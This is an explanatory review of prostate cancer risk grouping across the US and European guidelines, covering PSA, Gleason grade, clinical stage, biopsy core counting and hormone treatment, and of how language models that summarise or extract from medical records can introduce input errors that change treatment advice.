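# Language models in radiation oncology: prostate cancer risk inputs, clinical uses and safety

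## Prostate radiotherapy, its decisions, and the kinds of AI involved

Prostate cancer is the most common cancer in American men apart from skin cancers. *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Wei, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), a US urology guideline amended in February 2026, cites estimates of 333,830 new US diagnoses and 36,320 deaths for 2026. Some of these cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, so the first decision after a diagnosis is often whether to treat at all. For men who need treatment, the two main curative options are surgery to remove the prostate and radiotherapy, which kills cancer cells with ionising radiation.

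Radiation oncologists, the doctors who prescribe radiotherapy, base their decisions on a short list of facts scattered through a long medical record. Language models, AI systems trained on text to process and produce language, can now find and summarise those facts, draft messages to patients and suggest treatment. The seriousness of an error depends on which decision it affects.

### From a raised PSA to a diagnosis

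An imaginary man of 66 has a blood test that shows a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level of 7.1 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). PSA is a protein that the prostate secretes into semen. A little of it leaks into the blood, and more leaks when cancer, inflammation or benign enlargement disturbs the gland. Most men with a raised level do not have prostate cancer, and a normal level does not rule it out (Chakrabarti, Albertsen and colleagues, 2025, *The contemporary management of prostate cancer*). Most studies that set thresholds by age put the limit for men in their sixties at 4.5 ng/mL. His doctor repeats the test before ordering anything else, because a newly raised PSA falls back to normal in 25% to 40% of people. The man's level is still raised on the second test.

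An MRI scan comes next, and the radiologist marks one suspicious area. A urologist then uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue, at least two from the suspicious area and usually more from across the gland. A pathologist examines the cores under a microscope and grades any cancer by its pattern, from 3 (moderately abnormal glands) to 5 (sheets of abnormal cells with no glands left). The Gleason score on a biopsy is the sum of the most common pattern and the highest-grade pattern among the rest, or double the pattern if there is only one. A score of 3 + 4 = 7 means mostly pattern 3, while 4 + 3 = 7 means mostly pattern 4, which is worse. Grade Groups separate the two: Grade Group 1 is Gleason 6 or below, Grade Group 2 is 3 + 4, Grade Group 3 is 4 + 3, Grade Group 4 is Gleason 8, and Grade Group 5 is Gleason 9 or 10. The imaginary man has 3 + 4, Grade Group 2, in fewer than half of his cores.

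The clinical T stage describes how far the tumour extends locally. A doctor assigns it by feeling the prostate through the rectum. A T1 tumour is too small or too soft to feel, a T2 tumour can be felt but is confined to the prostate, a T3 tumour extends outside it, and a T4 tumour is fixed in place or has grown into a neighbouring structure such as the bladder or rectum. The stage used for risk grouping excludes MRI findings, even though MRI detects more. *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2022), the joint guideline of the American Urological Association and the American Society for Radiation Oncology, describes a study of 506 men in which MRI detected 51% of tumours at stage T3a or above and the rectal examination only 12%. An MRI report can therefore describe growth outside the prostate in a man whose clinical stage is correctly T1. The imaginary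 man's doctor feels nothing abnormal, so the tumour is T1.

A man's risk group depends on his PSA, grade, T stage and the share of cores with cancer, using thresholds given in the next section. This man is favourable intermediate risk. Had he been unfavourable intermediate or high risk, his doctors would have looked for spread with either a bone scan plus CT or MRI, or a PSMA PET scan. For a PSMA PET scan, a technician injects a radioactive tracer that binds to prostate-specific membrane antigen, a protein abundant on most prostate cancer cells, and the scanner maps where the tracer collects. The scan is more sensitive than older imaging, but its exact sensitivity is unsettled. It found 91% of lymph node disease in one trial of 302 men and 40% in a study of 764, so a negative scan does not rule out cancer in the lymph nodes.

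### The decisions

At the consultation, the man and his radiation oncologist discuss the options, starting from his risk group. The recommendations of Eastham and colleagues, as amended by their panel in 2026, differ sharply between risk groups. The choice also depends on his life expectancy, other illnesses, preferences, and current bladder, bowel and sexual function.

| Risk group | Surveillance or treatment | Radiation to the pelvic lymph nodes | Hormone treatment (ADT) with radiotherapy |
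|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Surveillance preferred | No | Not routinely |
| Favourable intermediate | Surveillance, radiotherapy or surgery | No | Not routinely |
| Unfavourable intermediate | Surgery, or radiotherapy with ADT | No | 4 to 6 months |
| High | Surgery, or radiotherapy with ADT | Optional | 18 to 36 months |

Active surveillance means regular PSA tests and repeat biopsies, with treatment delayed until the cancer shows signs of progressing. The best evidence for it is ProtecT, a trial that randomised 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. Deaths from any cause were nearly equal in the three arms, but metastases appeared at a rate of 6.3 per 1,000 person-years under monitoring, compared with 3.0 after radiotherapy and 2.4 after surgery. About two thirds of the men were low risk, so the trial is more reassuring for them than for the man in this example, who chooses radiotherapy.

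External beam radiotherapy aims radiation at the prostate from outside the body over a series of sessions, and oncologists increasingly use fewer sessions with a larger dose in each. In a trial of 1,200 men, 7 sessions controlled the cancer as well as 39, with more urinary and bowel trouble in the short term but no difference later. Brachytherapy puts the radioactive source inside the prostate, as permanent seeds or a temporary implant. Oncologists can combine the two treatments for higher-risk men. In the ASCENDE-RT trial of 398 men, all had external beam treatment, followed by either a seed implant or an extra dose of external beam radiation. At nine years, 83% of the implant group were free of recurrence, against 62% of the other group, but by year five 18.4% of the implant group had had severe urinary side effects, against 5.2%.

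Treating the pelvic lymph nodes is an open question only in high-risk disease. The main support for treating them is POP-RT, a trial of 214 men in which whole-pelvis radiation substantially reduced PSA failures and distant metastases. The trial found no difference in survival, but with so few men it could easily have missed one.

Androgen deprivation therapy (ADT) lowers or blocks testosterone, which prostate cancer needs to grow. Of the treatment decisions, whether to give ADT depends most on the risk group. In a trial of 415 men with locally advanced disease, three years of ADT alongside radiotherapy lowered the death rate by about 40%. In another trial of 2,028 men from every risk group, a short course lowered the death rate by about 19% in intermediate-risk men and made no clear difference in low-risk men. Men get the side effects whether or not they benefit from ADT: hot flashes, fatigue,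 low mood, weight gain, loss of libido and erections, thinner bones and greater insulin resistance. Some men at the top of the high-risk range also take the drug abiraterone for two years.

After radiotherapy, men have a PSA test every three to six months for two years, every six months until year five, and yearly after that. Biochemical recurrence after radiotherapy is usually defined as a PSA rise to at least 2 ng/mL above the lowest value reached. *The Evolving Management of Radiorecurrent Prostate Cancer* (2025) describes a work-up of PSMA PET, MRI and a new biopsy. In *Salvage Therapy for Prostate Cancer*, Morgan, Boorjian and colleagues (2025) insist on the biopsy before any retreatment of the prostate, because PET gives false positives and retreatment causes real harm. Severe urinary problems affect roughly 21% to 23% of men after retreatment with surgery or focused ultrasound, and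 5.6% to 9.6% after a second course of radiation. About half of well-selected men stay free of another PSA recurrence in the long term after retreatment. Yet up to 90% of men whose cancer returns after radiotherapy never get local retreatment and receive ADT alone. If the cancer has returned in the pelvic nodes, the choice of treatment depends on whether the first course of radiation covered them, so clinicians may need to find a treatment plan from ten years earlier.

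### Where the facts sit

PSA results are stored in a laboratory table, each with a date and a unit. The radiotherapy system, commonly Aria, stores doses and sessions in fixed fields, and the hospital's general record system, such as Epic, holds diagnosis codes and appointments. Most of the remaining information is written as prose. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the Mayo Clinic, lists consultation notes, staging summaries, pathology and radiology reports, prescriptions, follow-up notes and simulation orders (the instructions for the planning scan) among the text documents the specialty depends on. In the example, the Gleason score and core count are in the pathology report, the suspicious area is in the MRI report, and the result of the rectal examination is probably one line in a consultation note.

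Imaging reports are often written as free text, partly because findings come with qualifications. A radiologist who half suspects growth through the edge of the prostate can say so in a sentence but not in a tick-box. Habit is another reason. Professional societies have published structured formats for PSMA PET reports, but Xing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Vision-Language Model for PSMA PET/CT Report Generation, Visual Question Answering*, cite a study in which only 11% of clinical reports followed one.

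Sometimes the fact isn't recorded anywhere. *Quality of Care and Survival Outcomes Among Patients*, a study of 110 men at three Nigerian hospitals, found no documented T stage for 24 of them, 18 at a single hospital. Data in fixed fields can also be unclear. Ding and colleagues describe a team that pulled 15,724 cases from a radiotherapy database to train a model. The team kept only patients with a single diagnostic record and one clearly defined main treatment plan, which left 7,903, about half.

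### Four kinds of software

A rule-based algorithm is fixed code that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and anyone can check the rule by reading it. This makes it well suited to risk grouping. *Is Centralisation of Cancer Services Associated With Under‐Treatment of Patients* applied such an algorithm to stage, Gleason score and PSA in English cancer registry data, and identified 15,971 men with high-risk or locally advanced disease. A rule-based algorithm cannot detect a wrong input, so if it is given Grade Group 3 instead of Grade Group 2, it returns the wrong risk group every time.

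Prognostic models are built from the outcomes of earlier patients. The simplest are nomograms, which use PSA, grade and stage to estimate, for example, the percentage chance of recurrence within a set number of years. Newer models use digital images of the biopsy slides, and one test, from Artera, also predicts which men will benefit from adding ADT to radiation. All of these models output probabilities, whose reliability depends on how closely the patient resembles the men in the training data.

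Image tools work on scans, and the most familiar in radiotherapy is automatic contouring. Software outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on the planning scan so that the treatment team can aim at the prostate and spare the other two. Ding and colleagues judge that deep learning has improved the outlining of healthy organs more than that of the target, because the target depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as stage and nodal status.

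Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing. A general model is not built for any one medical task, and the same model can summarise a pathology report or draft a reply to a worried patient. The drawback of this flexibility is that, unlike with fixed code, a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer.

The distinction between language models and image tools is becoming less clear. Xing and colleagues combined the two into a system that drafts a PSMA PET report, answers questions about the scan and outlines the lesions. It detected lesions better than a standard image-only tool, scoring 0.74 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false lesions. Its outlines were slightly closer to the reference, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The scans used to train report writing came from different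 patients than those used for outlining, which limited testing of whether sentences in a drafted report matched lesions on the same scan.

### Extraction, retrieval and fabrication

Extraction means turning free text into defined fields. For example, a language model reads a pathologist's sentence about the left side of the gland and fills in "Grade Group: 2" and "positive cores: 3". A person can check each field against the report, which makes extraction one of the easier uses to test.

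Retrieval means giving the model passages from a guideline or a patient's record along with the question, so that it can draw on them instead of relying on what it learned in training. This lowers the risk of invented answers, but the passages themselves can be wrong. In the guideline by Eastham and colleagues, for example, one statement recommends abiraterone for certain men with a PSA of at least 40 ng/dL, while the discussion gives the threshold as 40 ng/mL, which is a hundred times higher and the only one of the two that makes sense. The guideline also puts new US prostate cancer cases for 2026 at 2,114,850, more than six times the figure in Wei and colleagues. A urologist would quickly notice either error, but a system that retrieves the wrong paragraph may repeat it.

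Fabrication, which many papers call hallucination, is a statement in the output with no support in the sources, such as a PSA value nobody measured or a scan that never took place. It gets the most attention, but Ding and colleagues also list omission of key details and a confident tone where the evidence is uncertain. They favour designs that separate calculation from writing. In one system for checking radiotherapy plans, separate fixed code compared the doses with the protocol limits, and the language model (LLaMA 4, with 109 billion parameters) only wrote up the results. In end-to-end tests, its summaries agreed with the code's output every time. These tests show that the model accurately reported numbers it was given, but finding the right numbers in years of notes is harder.

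### A wrong input in a fluent summary

The central safety concern is that a wrong fact in a well-written summary could affect a treatment decision without anyone noticing. Suppose a model summarises the imaginary man's record before his consultation and writes his Gleason score as 4 + 3 = 7. The total is still right, but the error would put him in Grade Group 3 and unfavourable intermediate risk, and the guideline's advice would change from no routine ADT to four to six months of it. If the summary gave Gleason 8, the advice would be 18 to 36 months. He would have the hot flashes, fatigue and bone loss for a benefit that Eastham and colleagues consider unproven in men with his actual disease.

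The reverse error is harder to notice. A man with 4 + 3 whose summary has 3 + 4 may not receive ADT that would have improved his odds of survival, and at first he would feel better without it. The mistake might surface only years later as a rising PSA, which would look like an ordinary recurrence.

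## Assigning a risk group from PSA, grade, stage and biopsy cores

A man's risk group depends on his PSA, Grade Group, clinical T stage and the share of his biopsy cores that contain cancer. The joint US guideline (AUA/ASTRO; Eastham et al.) combines these in one table and bases most of its treatment advice on the resulting group. The version below keeps the guideline's criteria and adds the ADT it advises with radiotherapy. PSA values are in ng/mL. A T2a tumour takes up no more than half of one lobe of the prostate, T2b more than half of one lobe, and T2c both lobes.

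| Risk group | Criteria | ADT with radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | PSA below 10 and Grade Group 1 and stage T1 to T2a | Not routinely |
| Favourable intermediate | Grade Group 1 with PSA 10 to below 20 or stage T2b to T2c and under 50% of cores positive; or Grade Group 2 with PSA below 10 and stage T1 to T2a and under 50% of cores positive | Not routinely |
| Unfavourable intermediate | Grade Group 1 with both PSA 10 to below 20 and stage T2b to T2c; or Grade Group 2 with at least one of PSA 10 to below 20, stage T2b to T2c, or 50% or more of cores positive; or Grade Group 3 with PSA below 20 | 4 to 6 months |
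| High | Any one of PSA above 20, Grade Group 4 or 5, or stage T3 | 18 to 36 months |
| Subgroup of high | At least two of PSA 40 or more, Gleason 8 or more, or stage T3 or more | ADT plus abiraterone and prednisone for 24 months |

There is good evidence that these inputs matter. In the panel's systematic review of 30 studies, each with between 1,062 and 19,684 men, higher PSA, grade and stage were each associated with more recurrences and more deaths from prostate cancer. This doesn't establish that 10 and 20 are the best PSA cutoffs. A PSA of 9.9 carries nearly the same risk as one of 10.1, but the two can put men in different groups, and men in the same group still have quite different outcomes.

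### Working through the table

It is easiest to start with the high-risk criteria, because any one of them is enough.

1. If the PSA is above 20, the Grade Group is 4 or 5, or the stage is T3, the man is high risk, and nothing else in his results can lower the group.
2. If he has a PSA below 10, Grade Group 1 and a stage of T1 to T2a, he is low risk, however many of his cores contain cancer.
3. Everyone else is intermediate risk. Grade Group 3 makes a man unfavourable. So does Grade Group 2 with a PSA of 10 or more, a T2b or T2c tumour, or cancer in at least half the cores. A man with Grade Group 1 is unfavourable only if he has both the higher PSA and the T2b or T2c tumour.
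4. The remaining men are favourable, apart from a few who fall into gaps in the table.

The 66-year-old in the earlier example has a PSA of 7.1, Grade Group 2, a T1 tumour and cancer in fewer than half his biopsy cores, so he reaches the last step and has favourable intermediate-risk disease.

A PSA of exactly 20 falls into one of the gaps, because the intermediate range ends just below 20 and the high range begins just above it. A man with Grade Group 1, stage T1c (a T1 tumour found by needle biopsy) and a PSA of 20.0 therefore belongs to no risk group. With Grade Group 2 and few positive cores, he would count as intermediate risk but fit neither of its subgroups. A doctor can use judgement or repeat the test, but a rule-based algorithm has to assign him to a group. If a programmer codes "below 20" as intermediate and everything else as high, a man with Grade Group 1 and few positive cores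 would be advised to have at least 18 months of ADT at a PSA of 20.0, but no ADT at 19.9.

The wording for Grade Group 1 causes a different problem because it combines an "or" with an "and". For example, a man might have Grade Group 1, a PSA of 12, stage T1c and cancer in 7 of 12 cores. If the 50% limit applies to every man in that line of the table, he is not favourable, but he is not unfavourable either, because that category also requires a T2b or T2c tumour. If the limit applies only to men with T2b or T2c tumours, he is favourable. The text supports both readings, so anyone turning the table into code has to choose one and should record the choice.

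### Counting the cores

MRI has made the share of positive cores harder to work out. A urologist now usually takes several cores from each suspicious area, as well as the systematic cores spread across the gland in a standard pattern. Needles aimed at a visible tumour tend to hit it, so counting each targeted core separately can make the cancer look more widespread than it is. Eastham and colleagues therefore count all the cores from one lesion as a single core, which is positive if any of them contains cancer.

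A man has a PSA of 8.2, Grade Group 2 and stage T1c. His urologist took 12 systematic cores, 5 of them positive, and 3 cores from one MRI lesion, all positive. A raw count gives 8 positive cores out of 15, or 53%, which would classify his cancer as unfavourable intermediate-risk. Under the guideline's rule the lesion counts once, giving 6 out of 13, or 46%, and his cancer is favourable intermediate-risk. With the raw count, he would get a recommendation for four to six months of ADT, which he should not routinely have. He would also be sent for staging scans and lose the option of active surveillance.

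The mistake changes the risk group only when about half the cores are positive. With 12 systematic cores and one lesion that gave 3 positive cores, the two methods disagree only when 5 systematic cores are positive. The range widens as urologists take more targeted cores. With two such lesions, the raw count gives the wrong group at 3 or 4 positive systematic cores, and with one lesion that gave 4 positive cores, at 4 or 5. In men with Grade Group 2, the count matters only if the PSA is below 10 and the stage is T1 to T2a, because the others are unfavourable anyway. Many men who ask whether they need ADT fit that description.

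A raw count can also understate the percentage of positive cores. If 7 of 12 systematic cores are positive and 3 cores from a suspicious area are negative, a raw count gives 7 out of 15, or 47%, and the man's disease looks favourable. Counting those 3 cores as one gives the correct figure of 7 out of 13, or 54%, which makes his disease unfavourable. A doctor relying on the raw count might not offer him ADT.

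A pathology report may not contain the numbers needed to calculate the percentage of positive cores. If it gives only a total, such as "8 of 15 cores positive", a reader can't calculate the right percentage without knowing how many cores came from each lesion. Reports also often give the percentage of cancer within a core, which is a different measurement. For example, if 3 of a man's 12 cores are positive and the worst one is 60% cancer, his percentage of positive cores is 25%.

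When the cores from one lesion have different grades, Eastham and colleagues use the highest. A lesion with cores of 3 + 3, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 therefore counts as one positive core with Gleason 4 + 3, which is Grade Group 3 and unfavourable whatever the core count. In the European Association of Urology guideline (*EAU*), Cornford, Tilki and colleagues (2026) note that pathologists may also report an overall score, based on how much of each pattern they found across all the positive biopsies. A small area of 4 + 3 among longer stretches of 3 + 4 could give an overall score of 3 + 4, and someone who copied that score would put the patient in Grade Group 2 instead of 3.

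### Clinical stage and MRI

Risk grouping leaves MRI findings out of the T stage. Cornford and colleagues describe a man whose tumour cannot be felt, with cancer in biopsies from both sides and growth beyond the prostate on MRI. His stage is cT1c (the "c" means clinical), with the MRI findings reported separately. He could easily be misstaged as T3 because of the growth seen on the scan, or as T2c because of the positive biopsies on both sides.

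Suppose an MRI report for the man with 6 of 13 positive cores describes probable extension through the edge of the gland. His stage is still T1c and his risk group favourable intermediate, with no routine ADT. If someone enters the MRI finding as T3, he is classed as high risk before anyone looks at his PSA, grade or cores. The advice changes to 18 to 36 months of ADT, and radiation to the pelvic lymph nodes becomes an option.

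The rule relies on examination even though MRI is more sensitive, because the studies that link stage to recurrence and death mostly staged tumours by examination. A T3 tumour that a doctor can feel is also likely to be more advanced than one visible only on a scan. Mixing the two would distort comparisons with older results. Men whose tumour extension is visible only on MRI are probably among the worst off in the lower group and would be among the best off in the higher one. Moving them up would therefore improve average outcomes in both groups without changing any man's prospects. Cornford and colleagues call this the Will Rogers phenomenon and expect it in stages read from PSMA PET scans.

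The American Joint Committee on Cancer explicitly bases clinical stage on the rectal examination alone, but the Union for International Cancer Control, whose staging system the European guideline uses, does not explicitly say this. Cornford and colleagues follow the stricter rule because their risk groups were based on it.

Eastham and colleagues accept that MRI findings can inform prognosis and treatment planning, so an oncologist might reasonably treat this man more intensively than his risk group suggests. The oncologist should record that in the notes as a judgement about one patient. Changing his stage to T3 would hide the judgement and lead later readers to think a doctor had felt the tumour outside the prostate.

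Other T stages in the record can cause the same confusion. A stage beginning with "p", such as pT3a, comes from tissue that a pathologist examined after surgery. A stage beginning with "mi" comes from PSMA PET, under a proposal from the European Association of Nuclear Medicine that neither staging body has endorsed. TX means the doctor could not assess the tumour. A missing examination is therefore not evidence for T1c, even when the biopsy followed a raised PSA.

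### From the group to hormone treatment

The length of ADT rises unevenly across the risk groups. Moving from favourable to unfavourable intermediate risk adds four to six months of treatment, while moving from unfavourable intermediate to high risk adds at least another 12 months and possibly 32. Mistakes at the high-risk boundary therefore tend to change treatment length more, and an incorrect T3 can move a man directly from the lowest risk group to high risk.

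Eastham and colleagues strongly recommend both courses of ADT on Grade A evidence. This is their highest rating, and it means that future research is unlikely to change their confidence. Their advice against routine ADT in low-risk and favourable intermediate-risk men is a moderate recommendation on Grade B evidence, so better studies could change it. Because the advice is only against routine use, ADT for a man with favourable intermediate-risk disease is not necessarily an error, but his doctor should be able to give a reason for it.

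Deciding whether a man qualifies for abiraterone means checking the same facts again. He qualifies if he has at least two of three features: a PSA of at least 40 ng/mL, Gleason 8 or higher, and stage T3 or higher. Men whose staging shows cancer in the pelvic lymph nodes also qualify. The recommendation is strong and based on Grade B evidence.

A wrong stage can lead to the wrong treatment advice even when the risk group stays the same. For example, a man with Gleason 8, a PSA of 15, a prostate that feels normal and extension on MRI is high risk because of his grade, and the guideline advises 18 to 36 months of ADT. If someone enters T3, he is still high risk, but he now has two of the three features, and the advice changes to two years of abiraterone and prednisone on top of ADT. A reviewer who checks only the risk group and not the inputs will miss the error.

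### The NCCN groups

Many American doctors use the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. The NCCN scheme uses the same four facts but divides men slightly differently. In 2026 its panel eliminated the very-low-risk group (Spratt, Srinivas and colleagues, *NCCN Guidelines® Insights*, 2026). Oliver Sartor, an oncologist interviewed in AJMC's *Rethinking Risk* (2026), links the decision to growing acceptance of active surveillance for Gleason 6 cancer as a whole. The AUA/ASTRO panel had already merged its very-low-risk and low-risk groups because the recommended management was the same. The advice in an older note that calls a man "very low risk" is therefore probably still current, even though the label is not.

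EAU (2025), the previous edition of the European guideline, summarises the NCCN rule: intermediate-risk disease is unfavourable if it has any of Grade Group 3, cancer in at least half of the systematic cores, or two or more intermediate-risk factors. Under this rule, the man with Grade Group 1, a PSA of 12 and 7 of 12 positive cores would be unfavourable on the core count alone. The rule also suggests counting only systematic cores in the fraction. The man with 5 of 12 positive cores and a positive MRI lesion would then have 42%, compared with 46% under the AUA/ASTRO rule, and is favourable either way. But a man with 6 of 12 positive systematic cores and a negative MRI lesion would have 50% by the first method and 46% by the second, so he would be unfavourable under NCCN and could be favourable under AUA/ASTRO.

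NCCN also separates high risk from very high risk. *Clinical Characteristics, Long‐Term Outcomes, and Prognostic Factors* (Shimabukuro, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria in a table adapted from NCCN's Version 2.2025. A man is high risk if he has a T3 or T4 tumour, Grade Group 4 or 5, or a PSA above 20. He is very high risk if he has at least two of the following: a T3 or T4 tumour, Grade Group 4 or 5, and a PSA above 40. A man with Grade Group 4, a T2 tumour and a PSA of 30 therefore stays in the high-risk group, because his PSA is above 20 but not above 40.

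These criteria for very high risk are almost the same as the AUA/ASTRO criteria for abiraterone. The apparent difference is that a PSA of exactly 40 meets the AUA/ASTRO criteria but not those in the NCCN table. The treatments are also similar. For very-high-risk men who have symptoms or are expected to live more than five years, the table lists surgery, or radiotherapy and ADT with or without 24 months of a drug from abiraterone's class. For men without symptoms who are expected to live five years or less, it lists radiotherapy, ADT or observation. Treatment therefore depends on symptoms and life expectancy as well as risk group.

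Shimabukuro and colleagues applied the newer definitions to 220 men treated at two Japanese hospitals between 2000 and 2019. Ten years after surgery, 94.1% of the high-risk men had not died of prostate cancer, compared with 80.0% of the very-high-risk men. This is consistent with very-high-risk men having worse disease, but the evidence is weak because only two high-risk men and three of the 14 very-high-risk men died of prostate cancer after surgery. None of the 52 men who had radiotherapy with 24 months of ADT died of prostate cancer, in either risk group. This doesn't show that radiotherapy works better than surgery, because the study was small and the men were not randomised.

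### The European groups

The European Association of Urology (EAU) revised its table in March 2026. The new version is simpler than the American ones, with no core count and no division of T2 tumours.

| EAU group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Grade Group 1, PSA below 10, T1 to T2a | Grade Group 1, PSA below 10, T1 to T2 |
| Favourable intermediate | Grade Group 2, PSA below 10, T1 to T2b; or Grade Group 1, PSA 10 to 20, T1 to T2b; or Grade Group 1, PSA below 10, T2b | Grade Group 2, PSA below 10, T1 to T2; or Grade Group 1, PSA 10 to 20, T1 to T2 |
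| Unfavourable intermediate | Grade Group 2, PSA 10 to 20, T1 to T2b; or Grade Group 3, T1 to T2b | Grade Group 2, PSA 10 to 20, T1 to T2; or Grade Group 3, T1 to T2 |
| High, localised | Grade Group 4 or 5, or PSA above 20, or T2c | Grade Group 4 or 5, or PSA above 20 |
| High, locally advanced | T3 to T4 or cancer in the lymph nodes, with any grade and PSA | Unchanged |

The biggest change is for T2c tumours, which the 2025 edition classed as high risk whatever the PSA and grade. In the 2026 edition, stage T2c does not affect the risk group. Both editions class a PSA of exactly 20 as intermediate risk. Both also base lymph node involvement on CT and bone scans, so a node detected only by PSMA PET does not make the cancer locally advanced.

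The Grade Group 3 criterion for unfavourable intermediate risk has no PSA limit, so a man with Grade Group 3 and a PSA of 25 also meets the criteria for high risk. Software that checks the groups from lowest to highest risk and stops at the first match will wrongly classify him as unfavourable intermediate risk. Checking the high-risk criteria first prevents this error.

Four imaginary men show how far apart the tables can be.

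| Man | AUA/ASTRO 2026 | EAU 2025 | EAU 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 1, PSA 6, T2c, 4 of 12 cores | Favourable intermediate | High | Low |
| Grade Group 2, PSA 8, T2c, 4 of 12 cores | Unfavourable intermediate | High | Favourable intermediate |
| Grade Group 2, PSA 8, T1c, 7 of 12 cores | Unfavourable intermediate | Favourable intermediate | Favourable intermediate |
| Grade Group 1, PSA 20.0, T1c, 3 of 12 cores | None | Favourable intermediate | Favourable intermediate |

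The first man went from high to low risk in a year without any change in his cancer. A clinic that took his risk group from the 2025 European table and his treatment from the US guideline would recommend 18 to 36 months of ADT, whereas using the US guideline for both would lead to no routine ADT. A recorded risk group is of little use without the name and year of the table used to assign it. The original PSA, grade, stage and core count are even more useful, because a later reader can apply the current table to them.

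Cornford and colleagues acknowledge that systems with more risk groups, such as NCCN's and Britain's five-group Cambridge system, predict death from prostate cancer better than the simpler EAU classification. They recommend splitting intermediate risk into favourable and unfavourable, which partly reduces this difference, and they consider their low and intermediate groups essentially similar to Cambridge's. The 2025 EAU guideline also cautioned that the studies comparing these systems were retrospective.

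The 2025 table was explicitly based on systematic biopsy, but the title of the 2026 table no longer includes this qualification. Targeted biopsies can give a man a higher grade than systematic ones would have, so his risk group may not carry the same prognosis as it did for earlier patients. Cornford and colleagues advise doctors to consider this shift when choosing treatment.

### Shorter courses of radiotherapy

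The risk group also affects how many sessions of radiotherapy a man might have. In October 2026, the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) replaced its 2018 guideline on hypofractionation, which means fewer sessions with a larger dose in each. ASTRO (2026) developed the new guideline with several other societies, including the American Urological Association, which endorsed it.

Moderate hypofractionation uses 2.4 to 3.4 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) per session, and ultrahypofractionation uses at least 5 Gy. *ASTRO Guideline Backs Hypofractionation Across Risk Groups in Localized Prostate Cancer* (Kret, 2026) reports that the task force now recommends the moderate form over conventional treatment for every risk group, at 60 to 62 Gy in 20 sessions or 70 Gy in 28. This means 9 to 24 fewer visits. The evidence is solid, as 11 randomised trials with more than 7,000 patients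 found similar cancer control, side effects and quality of life.

Recommendations for the shortest courses depend more on the risk group. The task force recommends ultrahypofractionation as an option for intermediate-risk men and for low-risk men who decline surveillance. Its recommendation for high-risk and very-high-risk men is only conditional. The usual schedule is 36.25 to 40 Gy in five sessions, preferably on nonconsecutive days over about two weeks. According to OncLive's *Hypofractionated radiation recommended for localized prostate cancer*, the 2018 guideline made only a conditional recommendation for five sessions, in low-risk and intermediate-risk men with a prostate smaller than 100 cubic centimetres.

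The case for five sessions is still less settled than that for 20 or 28. ASTRO's *Shorter radiation improves patient experience but not disease control for intermediate risk* describes NRG-GU005, a trial that randomised 698 intermediate-risk men to five sessions or a longer, moderate course. Men who had five sessions reported less decline in bowel, urinary and sexual function but were more likely to have a rise in PSA, a finding also reported in ASTRO's *News Releases*. Some of those rises may never lead to metastases or death. Even so, a man who cares most about avoiding a recurrence might reasonably choose the longer course, while another might prefer fewer side effects and visits.

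This choice also depends on factors that are not in the risk table. For men with substantial urinary symptoms, the task force conditionally prefers the moderate course, because larger doses per session may make those symptoms worse. Kret gives a score of 15 to 20 or higher on a standard symptom questionnaire as the commonly cited threshold. If the doctor also plans to treat the pelvic nodes, the nodes should receive conventional or near-conventional doses while the prostate receives the moderate schedule. Doctors should use ultrahypofractionation of the nodes only in a clinical trial.

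The task force treats the ADT decision as separate from the number of sessions. A man with unfavourable intermediate-risk disease has the same four to six months of ADT to consider whether he has five sessions or 28. A summary that describes the shorter course as "less treatment" could easily obscure this.

The February 2026 guideline by Eastham and colleagues still recommends ultrahypofractionation only conditionally for low-risk and intermediate-risk men, although another of its statements lists it among equivalent options for low-risk and favourable intermediate-risk men. A retrieval system that holds only this guideline would therefore give a man with unfavourable intermediate-risk disease a weaker recommendation for five-session treatment than ASTRO's October guideline does.

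## Reading PSA values over time

The risk tables use one PSA value, but a man's record may contain a dozen by the time he sees a radiation oncologist, and follow-up tests add more. Before treatment, someone has to pick the value that best reflects the untreated cancer. After treatment, the pattern matters more than any one result. A PSA value that is reassuring after radiotherapy can mean recurrence after surgery.

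### The baseline value

Risk grouping uses the baseline PSA, usually the last reliable result before the biopsy that found the cancer. Eastham and colleagues base this use of baseline PSA on 19 cohort studies of men who later had curative treatment, mostly surgery or radiotherapy. Their thresholds therefore apply to untreated men.

The most recent PSA is often the wrong one for assigning risk, because doctors may start ADT before radiotherapy and ADT lowers PSA sharply. Suppose a man has a PSA of 24, starts ADT, and has a PSA of 0.8 at his planning scan three months later. He is still high risk because his PSA was 24 before treatment. If a summary gives only the latest result, and his grade and stage alone would not make him high risk, he could get a much shorter course of ADT than the guideline advises, or none.

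Other events can also raise PSA. According to the 2026 EAU guideline, a urinary infection with fever can raise it above 100 ng/mL, and the level may take up to a year to return to normal. Sudden inability to pass urine raises PSA moderately. Doctors should wait at least a month after a biopsy before testing. A rectal examination has no effect, so a doctor who attributes a high result to one in a note is probably wrong.

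PSA also varies by about 15% in either direction in the same man, and by up to about 5% between laboratories. A man with Grade Group 2 cancer whose usual level is 9.2 ng/mL could get a result of 10.5, which would move him from favourable to unfavourable intermediate risk. For a first result between 3 and 10 in a man whose prostate feels normal, the EAU panel advises a second test after four weeks, in the same laboratory with the same assay. The panel cites a study in which a third of men with a PSA below 10 had a second result that differed from the first by more than 1.0 ng/mL.

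### Finasteride and dutasteride

Finasteride and dutasteride, which treat benign enlargement of the prostate, roughly halve PSA. A man who has taken finasteride for years and has a recorded PSA of 6.2 may therefore have an underlying level of about 12.4. If he has Grade Group 2, stage T1c disease and few positive cores, using the higher value moves him from favourable to unfavourable intermediate risk, which adds a short course of ADT to the advice.

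Under the EAU guideline, doctors should correct the PSA of men on these drugs when deciding whether to investigate further. Eastham and colleagues don't mention the drugs when they discuss PSA in risk grouping. Doubling the value for risk grouping is a sensible extension of the diagnostic advice, but a doctor who does it should record both numbers and the reason.

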